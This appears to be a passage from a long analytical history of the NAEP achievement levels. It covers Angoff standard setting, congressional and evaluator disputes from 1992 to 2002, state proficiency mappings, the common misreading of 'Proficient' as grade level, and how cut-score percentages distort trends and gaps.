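Kane's defence is convincing on the spread among judges. Disagreement between individuals does not refute a method that takes their average, and ACT's two half-panels set similar values for most cut scores. The defence is less convincing on the differences between kinds of question, because the extended-response cut scores were higher at every level in every grade of both subjects. Adding judges does not cancel errors that all run in one direction, and the final cut score then depends on how much weight each kind of question gets.

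The gaps between question types are a strong reason to distrust the 1992 cut scores, especially in reading, where the gaps were largest. Nobody had decided on educational grounds that a standard should rise or fall with the number of long questions on the test. The Board published the levels without knowing why the results differed, so it could not defend a particular mix of questions.

The case against the Angoff method in general is much weaker. The largest gaps were between Angoff cut scores and cut scores from a different method, and the data cannot show which method was at fault. The gaps between multiple-choice and short-answer questions do count against the Angoff ratings, but they were small or absent for several of the mathematics levels. The panel also had no evidence that another method, tried under the same conditions on the same questions, was more consistent. The National Academies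 wrote in 2017 that the Angoff method was still widely used, that the choice of method affects the standards, and that experts disagreed about the merits of the alternatives.

The judges may have been consistent. Edward Haertel, a measurement researcher, wrote in 2001 that better feedback had reduced the differences between question types but not removed them, and that they appeared across subjects. He thought the skills that different types of question demand might justify different standards. Suppose a description says that students can explain their reasoning, and a judge therefore expects a borderline student to write a decent explanation. If students who do well on multiple-choice questions are mostly poor at explaining, the long questions will give a much higher cut score, even though the judge has applied the same description throughout. The problem would then be that one point on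 one scale stands for several skills that students do not acquire together, which a new method for collecting judgments would not fix. This was close to GAO's objection.

### The 1994 conference

In October 1994 the Board and NCES held a three-day conference on standard setting for large-scale tests, where specialists debated these points. Vinovskis calls it productive but says it reached no consensus on many of the main issues. Some speakers described the Angoff method as fundamentally flawed, others defended it, and no method had everyone's support. Speakers also disagreed about whether even properly set standards would do any good, and some warned that standards could be vulnerable in court.

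James Popham, who moderated the last session, had the impression that most experts did not consider the method fundamentally flawed and believed that panels could make the judgments it required. The meeting was divided, however, and he was not relying on a count of votes. He also said that multiple-choice tests and essay questions might need different approaches. ACT had already tried this in 1992 but could not explain the results.

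Popham told the participants not to look for a level of precision "that is not attainable by normals", and said that standard setting was far sounder than it had been ten years before. He expected reasonable, professional work to produce standards that people would accept and no court would reject. The Academy's panel had asked for more, because a court could uphold a cut score without finding out whether the students above it could do what the description said.

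## 1994 to 2002: Congress keeps the levels provisional and a third evaluation rejects them

### The House votes to abolish the Board

Congress renewed NAEP's legal authority in 1994, a year after GAO and the National Academy of Education's panel reported. NAEP was popular, and the House had voted unanimously in May 1993 to extend the state-by-state tests for another round, but the House subcommittee responsible for schools voted to eliminate the Board. According to Vinovskis, the press attributed that vote mainly to the achievement levels. Jefferson McFarland, a House aide, complained that the Board had answered criticism with "their own critiques of the criticisms, and it just isn't constructive".

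Mark Musick, the Board's chairman, replied that abolishing it would shut the states out and "concentrate power in a single federal official", the NCES Commissioner. The National Governors' Association passed a resolution supporting the Board, which it valued for representing state and local interests and setting "national, not federal" goals.

State testing officials, who knew NAEP's weaknesses well, also defended the Board. In May 1994 a committee that included the states' testing directors unanimously endorsed the setting of levels. It argued that "standard-setting is not a science" and that critics put the Board in an impossible position if they called its standards inaccurate without saying what approach would be acceptable. (The National Academy of Education's panel had described one, but nobody had tried it.) The committee wanted NAEP to report results mainly by level, and to make clear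 that the levels were a policy decision by the Board.

In a split vote, the full House education committee approved renewing NAEP and abolishing the Board. The House as a whole then restored the Board, but for only two years, with at most $2 million a year and no power to choose subjects or set levels. The Senate had supported the Board since 1988 and insisted on keeping it, with explicit authority over the levels. The final law mostly followed the Senate's position but called the levels "developmental" to appease the House Democrats.

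### The text of the compromise

The 1994 law told the Board to develop "appropriate student performance levels" for each grade and subject. That ended the argument about whether "achievement goals" in the 1988 law had meant performance standards. The Board was to use the levels "on a developmental basis" until the Commissioner determined, based on an evaluation, that they were "reasonable, valid, and informative to the public".

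Accounts of this law disagree about its number. The *Improving America's Schools Act of 1994* (U.S. Congress, 1994) is Public Law 103-382. The source note in the U.S. Code's *National Assessment of Educational Progress* (1995) confirms this and gives the date as 20 October 1994. Vinovskis gives 103-227, but that number belongs to *Goals 2000* (U.S. Congress, 1994), a separate act from March of that year. The National Research Council's *Setting Reasonable and Useful Performance Standards* (1999), which contains the third evaluation of the levels, gives the right number in one place and 103-328 in another.

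### A trial with no end date

The clause gave the decision to the Commissioner, whose agency ran the test, not to the Board or the evaluators. The Commissioner could not lift the label without an evaluation, which the Secretary of Education had to arrange through a nationally recognised organisation. The law named the National Academy of Education and the National Academy of Sciences as examples.

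Congress did not define the three criteria. "Reasonable" presumably concerns how high the cut scores are, "valid" whether the descriptions are true of the students, and "informative" whether the public learns anything from the levels. The levels had to meet all three, but the law did not say how much evidence would be enough. The law put the new state tests under a similar clause, which asked only for high-quality data that were valid and reliable. Statisticians are better placed to judge those qualities than to judge whether a standard is reasonable. Bourque notes that the state tests were labeled "trial" for three rounds, after which the label was dropped.

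The clause set no deadline, and it did not require the Board to suspend the levels, change its method or try again by a certain date after a negative evaluation. The Secretary had to report the findings to Congress, the President and the nation. The Commissioner had to consider them when designing the competition for the contract to run NAEP, but the contractor was not responsible for adopting the levels. In the meantime, reports only had to make clear that the levels were developmental.

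Under this clause, the levels stayed in use unless somebody acted against them, even if the Board produced no evidence for them. The Board had little to gain, apart from prestige, from getting the provisional label removed. Its levels were already in NAEP's reports, and even after a favourable finding the Commissioner could have used "other methods or indicators" instead. A Commissioner with mixed or negative evidence could leave the label on. If members of the House wanted the levels withdrawn after a bad evaluation, they would need another law.

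### Warnings beside the results

NCES and the Board kept to the compromise they had reached over the 1992 reading report, whose footnotes cited four critical evaluations. The 1994 reading report was similar, but its footnotes named defenders of the Board's procedures as well as critics. It also stated that the Commissioner "has judged that the achievement levels are in a developmental status". The law had already given them that status and left the Commissioner only the decision to end it.

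The footnotes pointed to studies that rejected the Board's method of producing the figures on the page, but the figures reached far more people than the footnotes did. *Panel Assails Assessment Calculations* (Hoff, 1998) reported that President Clinton had cited the 40 percent of fourth-graders below Basic in several speeches, including a State of the Union address, to support a plan for volunteer tutors.

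By then, according to a Congressional Research Service report that Vinovskis quotes, acceptance of the levels seemed to have grown, or at least debate had become "much less frequent or audible". But in its last volume on NAEP, in 1997, the National Academy of Education's panel still called the levels flawed and asked the Board and NCES to examine them thoroughly.

### The Board overrules its science judges

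The 1996 science test gave the Board a new problem, although ACT used the same general method as in other subjects. Very few students in any grade reached Proficient and almost none reached Advanced, while an unusually large share of fourth-graders reached Basic. The eighth-grade judges also became the first NAEP panel to say they were dissatisfied with the process and its results. They were not confident that they agreed on what students at each level could do.

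ACT called the eighth-grade judges back, and they lowered their cut scores, which slightly raised the share of students at Proficient. Both times, members of the public set stricter standards than the educators, although the two groups had hardly differed in earlier subjects. ACT also tried several ways of recalculating the cut scores, but some still looked unreasonably high and others too low.

In February 1997 the Board's committee on achievement levels took over. It compared the results with an international science test for eighth-graders, with Advanced Placement results for twelfth-graders and with NAEP levels in other subjects. It then recommended changing seven of the nine cut scores. (The National Research Council also says that the committee raised four, lowered five and left two alone, which makes eleven, so one of its figures must be wrong.)

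These changes moved as many as 40 of the roughly 190 questions in a grade from one level to another. For example, suppose students have a good chance of answering a question correctly once they score 205. If the Advanced cut score is 210, the question is an example of Proficient work. If the Board lowers the cut to 200, it becomes an example of Advanced work, and the old descriptions of the two levels may no longer fit.

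The full Board adopted the new cut scores provisionally in March and asked for descriptions to match. In April a group of science educators who had helped plan the test refused to write the descriptions. They had looked at the questions near the new cuts and concluded that the skills involved did not match the Board's general definitions of Basic, Proficient and Advanced. The Board postponed the levels, and NCES published its main science report without them.

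In June a second group of educators succeeded by working in the opposite direction. They looked at which questions fell into each level and how students had answered them, then described what students at that level could do. When the Board discussed the result in August, its committee argued that Congress had asked for "useful" levels, although the word in the law was "appropriate", and that the new ones were more useful than the judges' originals. The Board approved the new levels and published a separate report, *What Do Students Know?*, in October 1997. Under the final cut scores, 33 percent of fourth-graders, 39 percent of eighth-graders and 43 percent of twelfth-graders were below Basic.

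The new descriptions had one advantage over the 1992 mathematics descriptions, which was that they came from students' actual answers. But they were no longer standards in the sense the Board had always claimed, because the Board had picked cut scores that put a believable share of students at each level and then found out what those students could already do. The report omitted the usual "should" and said that the levels described what students "know and are able to do", but only readers who knew the history would have seen why that mattered.

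The Board was entitled to overrule its judges, whose cut scores were only recommendations. But its report said that some of the scores "did not meet its criterion of reasonableness" without explaining the criterion. Outsiders could not tell how far a result had to be from the Advanced Placement figures before the Board would change it, or how the Board decided how much to change it. The Board also needed a reason for using such comparisons in science but not in mathematics and reading, where the National Academy of Education's panel had used similar ones in 1993 to argue that the levels were too high.

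### "Grading the Nation's Report Card"

The evaluation that the 1994 law required went to the National Academy of Sciences, whose research arm is the National Research Council. It was to take three years and cost $2 million. The Board was short of money and questioned the expense. One of its subcommittees predicted that the evaluators would study "many of the wrong things" and finish too late to be useful. The Council released *Grading the Nation's Report Card* in September 1998 and published it as a book in 1999. The report covered all of NAEP and discussed the levels in one chapter.

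The panel had 16 members under James Pellegrino, a professor of cognitive studies at Vanderbilt University. It reviewed the evaluations of 1991 to 1997, held a workshop on standard setting and studied the science levels in detail, but ran no new experiments with judges. It concluded that the procedures "remain fundamentally flawed", for three reasons.

The panel judged the results not believable, mainly because so few students reached Advanced compared with the number who did well in Advanced Placement courses. The Board's own decision to reject its science judges' results as unreasonable supported this view. The panel also repeated the 1993 finding that the cut scores depended on the type and difficulty of the questions.

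The panel's remaining reason was research on how well people estimate a student's chances of answering a question correctly. In a 1998 study it cites, Impara and Plake found that judges had particular trouble with students on the borderline between levels. The panel thought that errors most judges share were especially serious for the Advanced level. Borderline Advanced students answer most questions correctly, so a judge may round a 95 percent chance up to 100.

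The invented five-question test used earlier to explain the Angoff method shows why such small errors matter. A student with a score of 340 has at least a 95 percent chance of answering each of the three easiest questions correctly. A judge who treats all three as certain adds 0.07 of a question to the student's expected total, which raises the cut score by about 4 points. Near a score of 290, where each scale point changes the expected total more, the same error would raise the cut score by less than 2 points.

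The panel's explanation for a cut score that was too high is arithmetically sound, but it fits poorly with the 1992 evidence, which the panel also used to show that the judges were inconsistent. If judges had mainly been rounding up on easy questions, those questions should have produced the higher cut scores. They produced the lower ones at every level, including Advanced.

### What the panel wanted instead

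The panel was much more favourable to the idea of levels than to the way the Board set them. It thought reporting results against standards could be a significant improvement on scale scores. It asked the Board to say openly that its levels were judgments and did not reflect "some deeper scientific truth". The state testing officials had asked for nearly the same thing in 1994.

It also conceded that "no clearly proven alternatives exist". It said the small changes the Board's advisers were considering were unlikely to help much. It described two other methods as worth studying: the contrasting-groups method that the 1993 panel had used with teachers, and a newer "bookmark" procedure that did not average estimates for single questions. An appendix sketched a new model in which judges would look at larger collections of student work, have comparative data available and discuss the standards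 with policymakers.

The panel wanted a new process for tests based on new frameworks from 2003 onwards, with the descriptions written early enough to guide the people who wrote the questions. In science, the early description had been too vague to help much. It said that Proficient eighth-graders should begin to understand "the laws that apply to living and nonliving matter". The version written after the test included details that a question writer could use, such as that these students know light and sound travel at different speeds.

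The panel noted that standards in other fields rest on what happens to people who meet them. The US military bases its enlistment standards on how likely recruits with a given score are to complete their training. NAEP might eventually do something similar by basing the twelfth-grade standard partly on success in college, the eighth-grade standard on the chance of meeting the twelfth-grade one, and so on down to grade 4. That would require studies that followed students over time, which critics had been asking for since 1990. The panel admitted there was no consensus on which consequences should count.

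The panel thought the old levels could stay in use on a developmental basis until a new process existed. It also thought reports should carry strong warnings and concentrate on changes in the percentages from one test to the next, which even a badly chosen cut score can show.

But the size of the change depends on where the cut score is. Suppose every student in the invented population used earlier improves by 5 points, so the average rises from 280 to 285 and the standard deviation stays at 35. The share of students above 290 goes from about 39 to 44 percent, while the share above 350 goes from 2.3 to 3.2 percent. The increase in the share is about six times as large at the lower cut, even though every student improved by the same amount.

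The panel also said there was too little research to know how the public understood the levels, so the evaluation could not determine whether they were "informative to the public", one of the criteria in the law.

Finn, the Board's first chair, treated the report as a victory. He told Hoff that the panel had "acknowledged that achievement levels are here to stay" and that setting them was a matter of judgment. Pellegrino said the panel criticized the process but supported the concept. Both descriptions were accurate, and the Board could keep reporting by level without contradicting the panel's advice.

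### The Board and its advisers reply

The Board was more conciliatory than it had been in 1991 or 1993. *NAEP Levels Found To Be Flawed*, by FairTest, an advocacy group critical of standardised testing, noted that this time the Board had asked the Council for advice on improving the process instead of attacking its critics.

In June 1999 the Board unanimously approved the seven-page response that Congress had ordered. Education Week's *NAGB Will Keep Achievement Levels-For Time Being* (1999) reports that in it the Board called the Angoff method "state of the art". The Board said it had looked for other methods in 1996 and found none more reliable, and it would not discard an established one without "good, solid evidence" of something better. But it promised pilot tests of the most promising alternatives and a nine-month review of its policies. Any change would take effect no earlier than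 the 2004 mathematics test. Musick said the Board was "not wedded" to its method. Lauress Wise, a member of the Council's panel, called the paper "very constructive" for the most part.

The Board's technical advisers conceded less. In 2000 Ronald Hambleton, who had worked with the Board since the first levels, published a reply with ten colleagues. Buckendahl, Davis and Eckhout (2005), in *Review of NAEP Materials*, summarise the reply's main objections: the panel had used the words "fundamentally flawed" without evidence, had not thoroughly reviewed the research on standard setting, and had proposed an alternative that nobody had tested or submitted to peer review. They also cite the reply on the need to examine NAEP's methods carefully. Buckendahl and colleagues point out that anyone who advises on a process has an interest in conclusions about it. Hambleton's university was itself a partner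 in the evaluation for which they wrote their summary.

The objection about the alternative is weaker than the others, because the panel had offered its model only as a starting point for discussion. The complaint about evidence is more substantial. Bourque, too, objected that the panel had relied on older studies and presented no new research. According to NCES, the panel justified this by saying that the process had not changed substantially since evaluators first identified the problems.

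By 1998 ACT had set levels in seven subjects and had modified the Angoff method so much that people called the result the ACT/NAEP method. For long questions, judges now estimated the average score that borderline students would get instead of picking out sample papers, which was much closer to what they did for right-or-wrong questions. ACT also gave judges more feedback between rounds, showing them what their ratings implied for a whole test booklet as well as for each question. From 1998 the Board approved the descriptions after a public review and before the judges met, so that nobody would rewrite them once the ratings were in.

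The last change addressed a real fault in the 1992 exercise but came too late for the science levels. Haertel noted that the better feedback had narrowed the gaps between types of question without closing them. The 1996 science panels, which followed four years of refinements, produced the results that the Board itself found hardest to accept.

Haertel also restated the objection to the judges' task. He argued that the borderline student in the descriptions has a combination of skills that no real student has, so a teacher's experience with real students is not enough to predict how the borderline student would answer. Mark Reckase, who had helped to run NAEP's standard setting and was one of Hambleton's co-authors, replied that people do complex tasks every day if they have the background and training. The National Academies quote him as saying that the judges were confident they had done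 their task well and that there was "no solid evidence" to the contrary. The judges' confidence is weak evidence, since most panels had it but the eighth-grade science panel did not. The 1993 panel had called the task virtually impossible, but Reckase was right that a difficult task is not necessarily an impossible one.

### From "developmental" to "trial"

Congress next rewrote the clause in the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, which made states set standards on their own tests and take part in NAEP if they wanted federal school aid. Bourque sets the three laws side by side. Their main provisions on the levels were these:

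| | 1988 | 1994 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the law | Achievement goals | Student performance levels | Student achievement levels |
| Status | None given | "Developmental basis" | "Trial basis" |
| How to set them | By a national consensus approach | By a national consensus approach | By widely accepted professional testing standards and a national consensus approach |
| Who can end the provisional status | Not applicable | The Commissioner, after an evaluation | The Commissioner, after an evaluation |

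Bourque thought the word "trial" perhaps moved the levels forward a little. The reference to professional standards and the review of draft levels by state education officials were new. But the 2001 law kept the three criteria for ending the trial, and again set no deadline and attached no penalty to a negative evaluation. The current U.S. Code adds a fourth word, "reliable", to the list of what evaluators must examine.

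By then the Commissioner had received the evaluation that the 1994 clause called for, and it was negative. NCES's *The Status of Achievement Levels*, a statement issued under the new law, quoted the evaluation's "fundamentally flawed" verdict in full and agreed that people should use the levels with caution. It added that nobody had yet identified a proven alternative, and that NCES and the Board considered the levels useful for tracking trends, a use the panel had accepted. NCES therefore kept the levels on a trial basis.

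## How "Proficient" came to be used and misread

The No Child Left Behind Act, which President George W. Bush signed in January 2002, put the levels on a "trial basis". It also made proficiency the goal of American school policy, but left the states to define the word. States had to test pupils in reading and mathematics in every grade from 3 to 8. According to the Congressional Research Service's *K-12 Education*, they also had to judge every school by its progress towards making all pupils proficient by the end of the 2013–14 school year.

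### Fifty definitions and one common scale

States had to define levels called basic, proficient and advanced, the names the Board had used since 1990. The U.S. Code (2011) left states free to revise their standards. A state with a high proficient line would have more failing schools, so the law gave states a reason to set the line low. Education Week (2002) reported that Louisiana would count pupils as proficient if they reached the state's "basic" level. To avoid confusion, the state renamed its old proficient level "mastery".

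Hoff (2007) reported in *Not All Agree on Meaning of NCLB Proficiency* that there were by then 50 definitions of proficient, and that policymakers were sending mixed messages about how to judge them. Mark Schneider, a former NCES Commissioner, complained that many pupils who counted as proficient lacked basic skills. In *The Proficiency Delusion* (2010), he suggested that Congress had left the cut scores to the states partly because of the fight in the late 1990s over President Clinton's plan for a voluntary national test.

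NAEP could show how far the definitions differed, since samples of students in every state took it. Olson (2002) pointed out in *Want to Confirm State Test Scores?* that the law did not explicitly make NAEP a check on state tests. The Board was nonetheless ready for the comparison, and in March 2002 one of its committees presented a report on how to use NAEP to confirm state results.

The law did not require pupils to reach NAEP Proficient. But its goal was for every pupil to be proficient, so when some experts criticised states for not matching the NAEP level, they came close to demanding that every pupil reach it. A 2006 commentary in Education Week called such expectations absurd and argued that even the highest-scoring countries could not come close to meeting them.

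### Placing a state's line on NAEP's scale

NCES has published comparisons of the states' standards for proficiency since 2003. *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (Yee and Cramer 2026) explains the method with an example. Suppose 70 percent of a state's students meet the state's standard. NCES finds the NAEP score that the top 70 percent of students in that state reached, which is 241 in the example. That score is the state standard's "NAEP equivalent". It would be three points above NAEP's cut score for Proficient in fourth-grade reading (238), but eight points below the one in fourth-grade mathematics (249).

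The method matches only percentages, so it doesn't show that the 70 percent who passed the state test are the same students as the top 70 percent on NAEP. The less the two tests have in common, the less likely the two groups are to be the same. NCES therefore flags states where the match looks weak, and leaves out some states where many eighth-graders take an algebra or geometry test instead of the ordinary math test.

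The newest results, in NCES's *2024 preliminary findings*, use state tests from the 2023–24 school year. The table shows how many states had a cutoff for "proficient" in each NAEP range, counting the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico as states. No state's cutoff reached NAEP Advanced.

| State standards, 2024 | Below NAEP Basic | NAEP Basic | NAEP Proficient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 reading | 3 | 46 | 2 | 51 |
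| Grade 4 mathematics | 1 | 39 | 12 | 52 |
| Grade 8 reading | 2 | 39 | 10 | 51 |
| Grade 8 mathematics | 2 | 26 | 11 | 39 |

Only Massachusetts and Rhode Island had lines in the NAEP Proficient range in both subjects and both grades. Virginia's and Iowa's reading lines were below NAEP Basic in both grades. *Comparing States' Standards for Proficiency in Math and Reading* (McGrath, 2026) roughly estimates that the average line in each of those two states is about 40 points, or one standard deviation, below NAEP Proficient. "Proficient" can also mean different things within a state. Alabama's line is at about the cut score for NAEP Basic in fourth-grade reading, but at about the cut score for NAEP Proficient in fourth-grade mathematics.

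These figures may change. NCES took them from published state percentages and planned a fuller report for later in 2026. Last time, results for 11 states changed between the preliminary and the official version.

Over the longer term, states have raised their lines a good deal. In fourth-grade reading, 26 of the 48 states with complete data had lines below NAEP Basic in 2013, but only two did in 2022. The distance between the highest and lowest state lines shrank from 76 points to 49. After an earlier round of the mapping, Peggy Carr of NCES told reporters, "The bottom is coming up," according to K-12 Dive. Carr thought states had raised their standards because they could see how they compared with others. That is plausible, though the mapping alone can't show why states raised them.

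Short-term changes are harder to interpret. The number of states in the Proficient range for fourth-grade reading fell from six in 2022 to two in the preliminary 2024 findings, but the 2022 report counted a state as in the range if its margin of error reached the cut score, and the 2024 findings have no margins of error. A state's cut score can also move on NAEP's scale without the state changing it. If more pupils pass the state test while NAEP scores stay flat, the cut score maps to a lower NAEP score. McGrath found this kind of downward drift between 2022 and 2024, and thought it was probably because schools had become more familiar with their own state's test.

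Ranking the states' lines requires only NAEP's scale, not its achievement levels. Virginia's line would be lower than Massachusetts's even if the Board had never defined Proficient. The evaluators' criticisms of the levels therefore have little effect on the ranking, but they matter a great deal to the conclusion that a state's standard is too low because it falls short of NAEP Proficient. NCES tells readers not to draw that conclusion. Yee and Cramer write that the mapping does not imply that NAEP's levels are more valid than the states' or that states should copy them, and they repeat that the levels are being used on a trial basis.

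### "Below grade level"

In 2024, 31 percent of fourth-graders, 30 percent of eighth-graders and 35 percent of twelfth-graders were at or above NAEP Proficient in reading, according to USAFacts' *What percentage of students in the US are proficient in reading?* Many people conclude from such figures that about two-thirds of American children read below grade level.

Members of both parties have misread "Proficient" as meaning grade level. Miguel Cardona, President Biden's Secretary of Education, told a congressional hearing on 18 April 2023 that two-thirds of students were below grade level. Diane Ravitch, a historian of education who had served on the Board, called this an "egregious error" in *Tom Loveless Why NAEP Proficient Is a High Standard* (2023). In 2016 Campbell Brown of The 74, an education news site, said in a video addressed to the next president that two out of three eighth-graders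 could not read or do mathematics at grade level, and cited NAEP when challenged.

Advocacy groups have gone further. The Center for Education Reform's *The Nation's Report Card* (2025), a collection of the group's past commentary, says that Proficient is "widely recognized as grade level". Because 32 percent of eighth-graders were Proficient in science in 2011, it also claims that the other 68 percent "lack a basic understanding" of the subject, even though that 68 percent includes every student at NAEP Basic.

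NCES's *Explore Results for the 2024 NAEP Reading Assessment* warns that NAEP Proficient "does not represent grade-level proficiency as determined by other assessment standards", such as state or district tests. The Wyoming Department of Education's *5 Tips for Interpreting NAEP Results* (2025) adds that NAEP's standard is higher than most states' standards for proficient or grade-level work. Bourque and Susan Loomis had already written in 2001 that Proficient did not refer to "at grade" performance.

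But the Board's own wording also contributed to the misreading. Its 1990 definitions placed Advanced beyond mastery of grade-level work, which suggested that Proficient meant mastery of that work. Its 1993 policy, reprinted in the National Academies' *Interpretations and Uses of NAEP Achievement Levels* (2017), called the levels expectations of what students should know "at each grade level". The Board may have meant only that it set separate levels for grades 4, 8 and 12, but a parent would probably not read it that way. The Board also took its phrase about challenging subject matter from the Charlottesville goal for students leaving those grades, and in ordinary English a child who finishes fourth grade without meeting a goal for that point is behind.

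The National Academies found little evidence that users understood what Proficient meant. They thought the phrase "challenging subject matter" was so imprecise that readers had to guess its meaning. The official warning does not help much, because it rules out misreadings of Proficient without defining it.

### Loveless's case against the benchmark

Tom Loveless, an education researcher, challenged Brown on Twitter and then wrote up the argument in *The NAEP proficiency myth*, published by Brookings in 2016. He argued that NAEP Proficient is well above grade level and that it is a bad basis for education policy.

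Loveless drew some of his evidence from past NAEP results. In 1990 only 15 percent of eighth-graders reached Proficient in mathematics. By 2015 the average eighth-grade score had risen 19 points, from 263 to 282. Loveless counted this as almost two years of learning, using many analysts' rule of thumb that ten points equal a year. Yet two-thirds of eighth-graders still scored below 299, the cut score for Proficient. He also cited estimates by Gary Phillips, of the American Institutes for Research, of how eighth-graders abroad would have done on NAEP, based on a 2007 international mathematics test. In Singapore, the top scorer, 73 percent would have reached Proficient, compared with 57 percent in Japan, 26 percent in the United States and 9 percent in Norway.

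Loveless's most surprising figures were for students who had taken hard courses. In 2015, 30 percent of twelfth-graders who had taken or were taking calculus scored below Proficient in mathematics, as did 69 percent of those whose highest course was pre-calculus.

The figures show that Proficient is a demanding level, but they are less direct evidence of how it compares with grade level. Phillips's estimates are approximate, and a Norwegian eighth-grader who falls short of NAEP Proficient could still be on track by Norwegian standards. The calculus figures come from twelfth-graders, who have little reason to try hard on NAEP. The test they took is also the only one in the two main subjects that no longer uses the 1992 cut scores.

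*Literacy and NAEP Proficient*, a later article by Loveless, draws on a 2018 study in which more than 1,800 fourth-graders took a NAEP reading test and then read aloud. Students at NAEP Basic read an average of 123 words correctly per minute. The median for fourth-graders in the middle of the school year is 120, according to norms other researchers compiled from similar tests. Students at NAEP Proficient averaged 142, almost exactly the 75th percentile. Accuracy was 96 percent for the Basic group and 97 percent for the Proficient group. Reading aloud is only part of reading, and the norms come from tests given in different ways. Even so, these results make it hard to describe the Basic group as children who can't read.

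In 2011 Florida's fourth-graders tied for first place among 53 participants, most of them countries, on an international reading test. That same year, 65 percent of them scored below NAEP Proficient.

### Three meanings of grade level

Finn, the Board's first chair, agreed with Loveless that Proficient had nothing to do with being on grade level, but he thought Loveless was wrong to defend the idea of grade level. In *The Value of NAEP Achievement Levels*, a reply in Education Next from the same year, Finn explained that "fifth-grade level" on older tests was just the average score of fifth-graders. It did not show whether they had learned the fifth-grade curriculum.

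This is a good objection, and it shows that the argument has been so hard to settle because "grade level" has more than one meaning. If it means the typical performance of students in the grade, about half of all students are below it by definition, and the reading study suggests that the typical fourth-grader is at NAEP Basic. If it means the state's own standard, it is below NAEP Proficient in most states, as the mapping studies show. Finn preferred a third meaning, readiness to succeed in the following grade, which is very close to the Board's 1990 definition of Proficient students as well prepared for the next level of schooling. By that definition, a student below Proficient was not on grade level "properly understood", in Finn's words, but the Board had dropped the claim about preparation in 1993.

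Finn's main defence was that the level is an aspiration. The Board knew that most young Americans had not reached Proficient when it made that level the goal. If the best Asian systems get 60 or 70 percent of their students there, he wrote, it would be "nothing short of transformational" for the United States to do the same. He also cited research showing that Proficient in twelfth-grade reading corresponds fairly closely to readiness for college. The National Academies reported the same match for reading, but in mathematics the score for academic preparedness is below the Proficient cut.

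Loveless replied in his later article that he did not want a measuring instrument to be aspirational, any more than he wanted a thermometer to be. The comparison is a little unfair, because NAEP still publishes plain scale scores, and a doctor needs some idea of a healthy temperature as well as a thermometer. A public board may reasonably set a high target. But if Proficient is where students ought to be one day, the share below it shows how many have yet to reach that goal, and can't also serve as proof that schools are failing to teach what they are supposed to teach now. Evidence about college readiness at 17 or 18 also doesn't show that the fourth-grade cut score is in the right place.

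### An appeal to the Board

On 15 July 2026 a House committee considered ten bills to help dismantle the Department of Education. Its chairman, Tim Walberg, argued that "too many children can't read or do math at grade level". Lesley (2026), in *Open Letter to the National Assessment Governing Board*, cited this as the newest example of misuse and told the Board that its silence was "acquiescence". (Walberg's sentence, as Lesley quotes it, does not mention NAEP or give a number, so it is a weaker example than Cardona's.)

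Bruce Lesley, a children's advocate, asked the Board and NCES to correct federal officials publicly whenever they equate NAEP Proficient with grade level. He also wanted every release of results to include a plain explanation of the term and the comparison of state standards. The Board had put "NAEP" in front of each level's name in 2018 to separate its terms from everyday ones, but Lesley thought this had failed and asked for new names. James Harvey, who led a group of school superintendents, had suggested replacing "Proficient" with something like "high".

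Renaming "Proficient" would address the cause of the confusion more directly than another warning. It would also make the level easier to defend as an aspiration, since few people would assume that a child who scored below a level called "high" can't read.

Lesley's own correction goes too far. He argues that state standards for grade-level reading correspond to NAEP Basic, and that roughly two-thirds of fourth-graders are therefore at or above grade level. Most states' cutoffs do fall in the Basic range, but that range runs from 208 to 237. In a state with a cutoff of 225, a student who scores 215 is at NAEP Basic but below the state's standard. The share of students who meet their state's standard is therefore likely to be lower than the share at or above NAEP Basic, at least where the state's cutoff is well inside the range.

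### What a percentage above a line hides

Even readers who know what Proficient means can be misled by changes in the share of students who reach it, because the size of a change depends on where the cut score is, as in the earlier example of a 5-point gain. If scores follow a bell curve with average m and standard deviation s, the share above a cut score c is

1 − Φ((c − m)/s)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. If every student improves by 0.1 standard deviations, about 4 points on NAEP, the share above a cut score at the old average rises by 4.0 percentage points, from 50.0 to 54.0 percent. With a cut 1.5 standard deviations above the average, it rises by only 1.4 points, from 6.7 to 8.1 percent, because fewer students are just below the line.

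A state can therefore report faster progress than its neighbour because its line is closer to the middle of its students' scores. The problem is worse when comparing groups of students, because the same line falls at a different place in each group's scores. Suppose two groups' scores have the same spread, but group B's average is 0.8 standard deviations below group A's. If everyone in both groups again improves by 0.1 standard deviations, the real distance between the groups does not change.

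| Position of the line | Group A above it | Group B above it | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At A's old average | 50.0% → 54.0% | 21.2% → 24.2% | 28.8 → 29.8 |
| At B's old average | 78.8% → 81.6% | 50.0% → 54.0% | 28.8 → 27.6 |

The gap seems to grow at the higher line and shrink at the lower one. The reported direction can even be the opposite of the true one. If group B improves by 0.12 standard deviations and group A by 0.10, B is catching up, but the gap at the higher line still widens from 28.8 to 29.2 points.

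Paul Holland, a statistician at ETS, worked out the general problem just as No Child Left Behind was taking effect. In *Two Measures of Change in the Gaps Between the CDFs* (2002), he started from a curve for each group that shows the percentage of its students who score below each point on the scale. The vertical distance between the curves is the gap in the percentage of students below a given score, and the horizontal distance is the gap in scores at a given percentile, such as the median. Holland showed that the small shifts in these curves that often occur in real data can easily lead the two measures to give contradictory results about whether a gap has grown. He recommended showing more of the data alongside either measure.

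The Board saw this approach applied to its own test in March 2002. *Testing Experts Develop New Method of Presenting Achievement-Gap Data* (Olson, 2002) described results for fourth-grade mathematics in one state. In 1996, more than half of the students from low-income families were below Basic, compared with about 23 percent of better-off students. By 2000, the figures were about 40 and 15 percent, so the gap had narrowed from at least 27 percentage points to about 25. At the 30th percentile, the gap in scores had fallen from 26 points to 20, a much clearer improvement. Holland called the fuller picture "truth in gaps".

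Andrew Ho, a testing researcher now at Harvard, extended the criticism to proficiency percentages in general in *The Problem With "Proficiency"* (2008). He showed that these percentages can misrepresent trends, gaps and changes in gaps, and that nobody can reliably correct the distortion without other data on the distribution of scores. Average scores avoid much of the problem, but they are hard to interpret, which is why the Board created the levels. In *Reclaiming "months of learning"* (2023), a memo to one of the Board's committees, Ho noted that between 2019 and 2022 the average fourth-grade reading score had fallen by 3 points and the share of students at Proficient by 2 percentage points. Most people, he wrote, could not tell whether either change was large. He proposed reporting progress in months of learning.

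The choice of statistic also affected what schools and officials paid attention to. In January 2023 Schneider, who by then directed the federal institute that includes NCES, told Education Week that the country had been so focused on getting everyone past the proficiency mark that it "paid less attention than we should have" to students below Basic, whose results were getting worse. Albert Shanker had feared in 1990 that a single cutoff would have this effect, and No Child Left Behind later made one cutoff matter most.

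## 2003 to 2026: a milder verdict and an unfinished trial

### New tests, old cut scores

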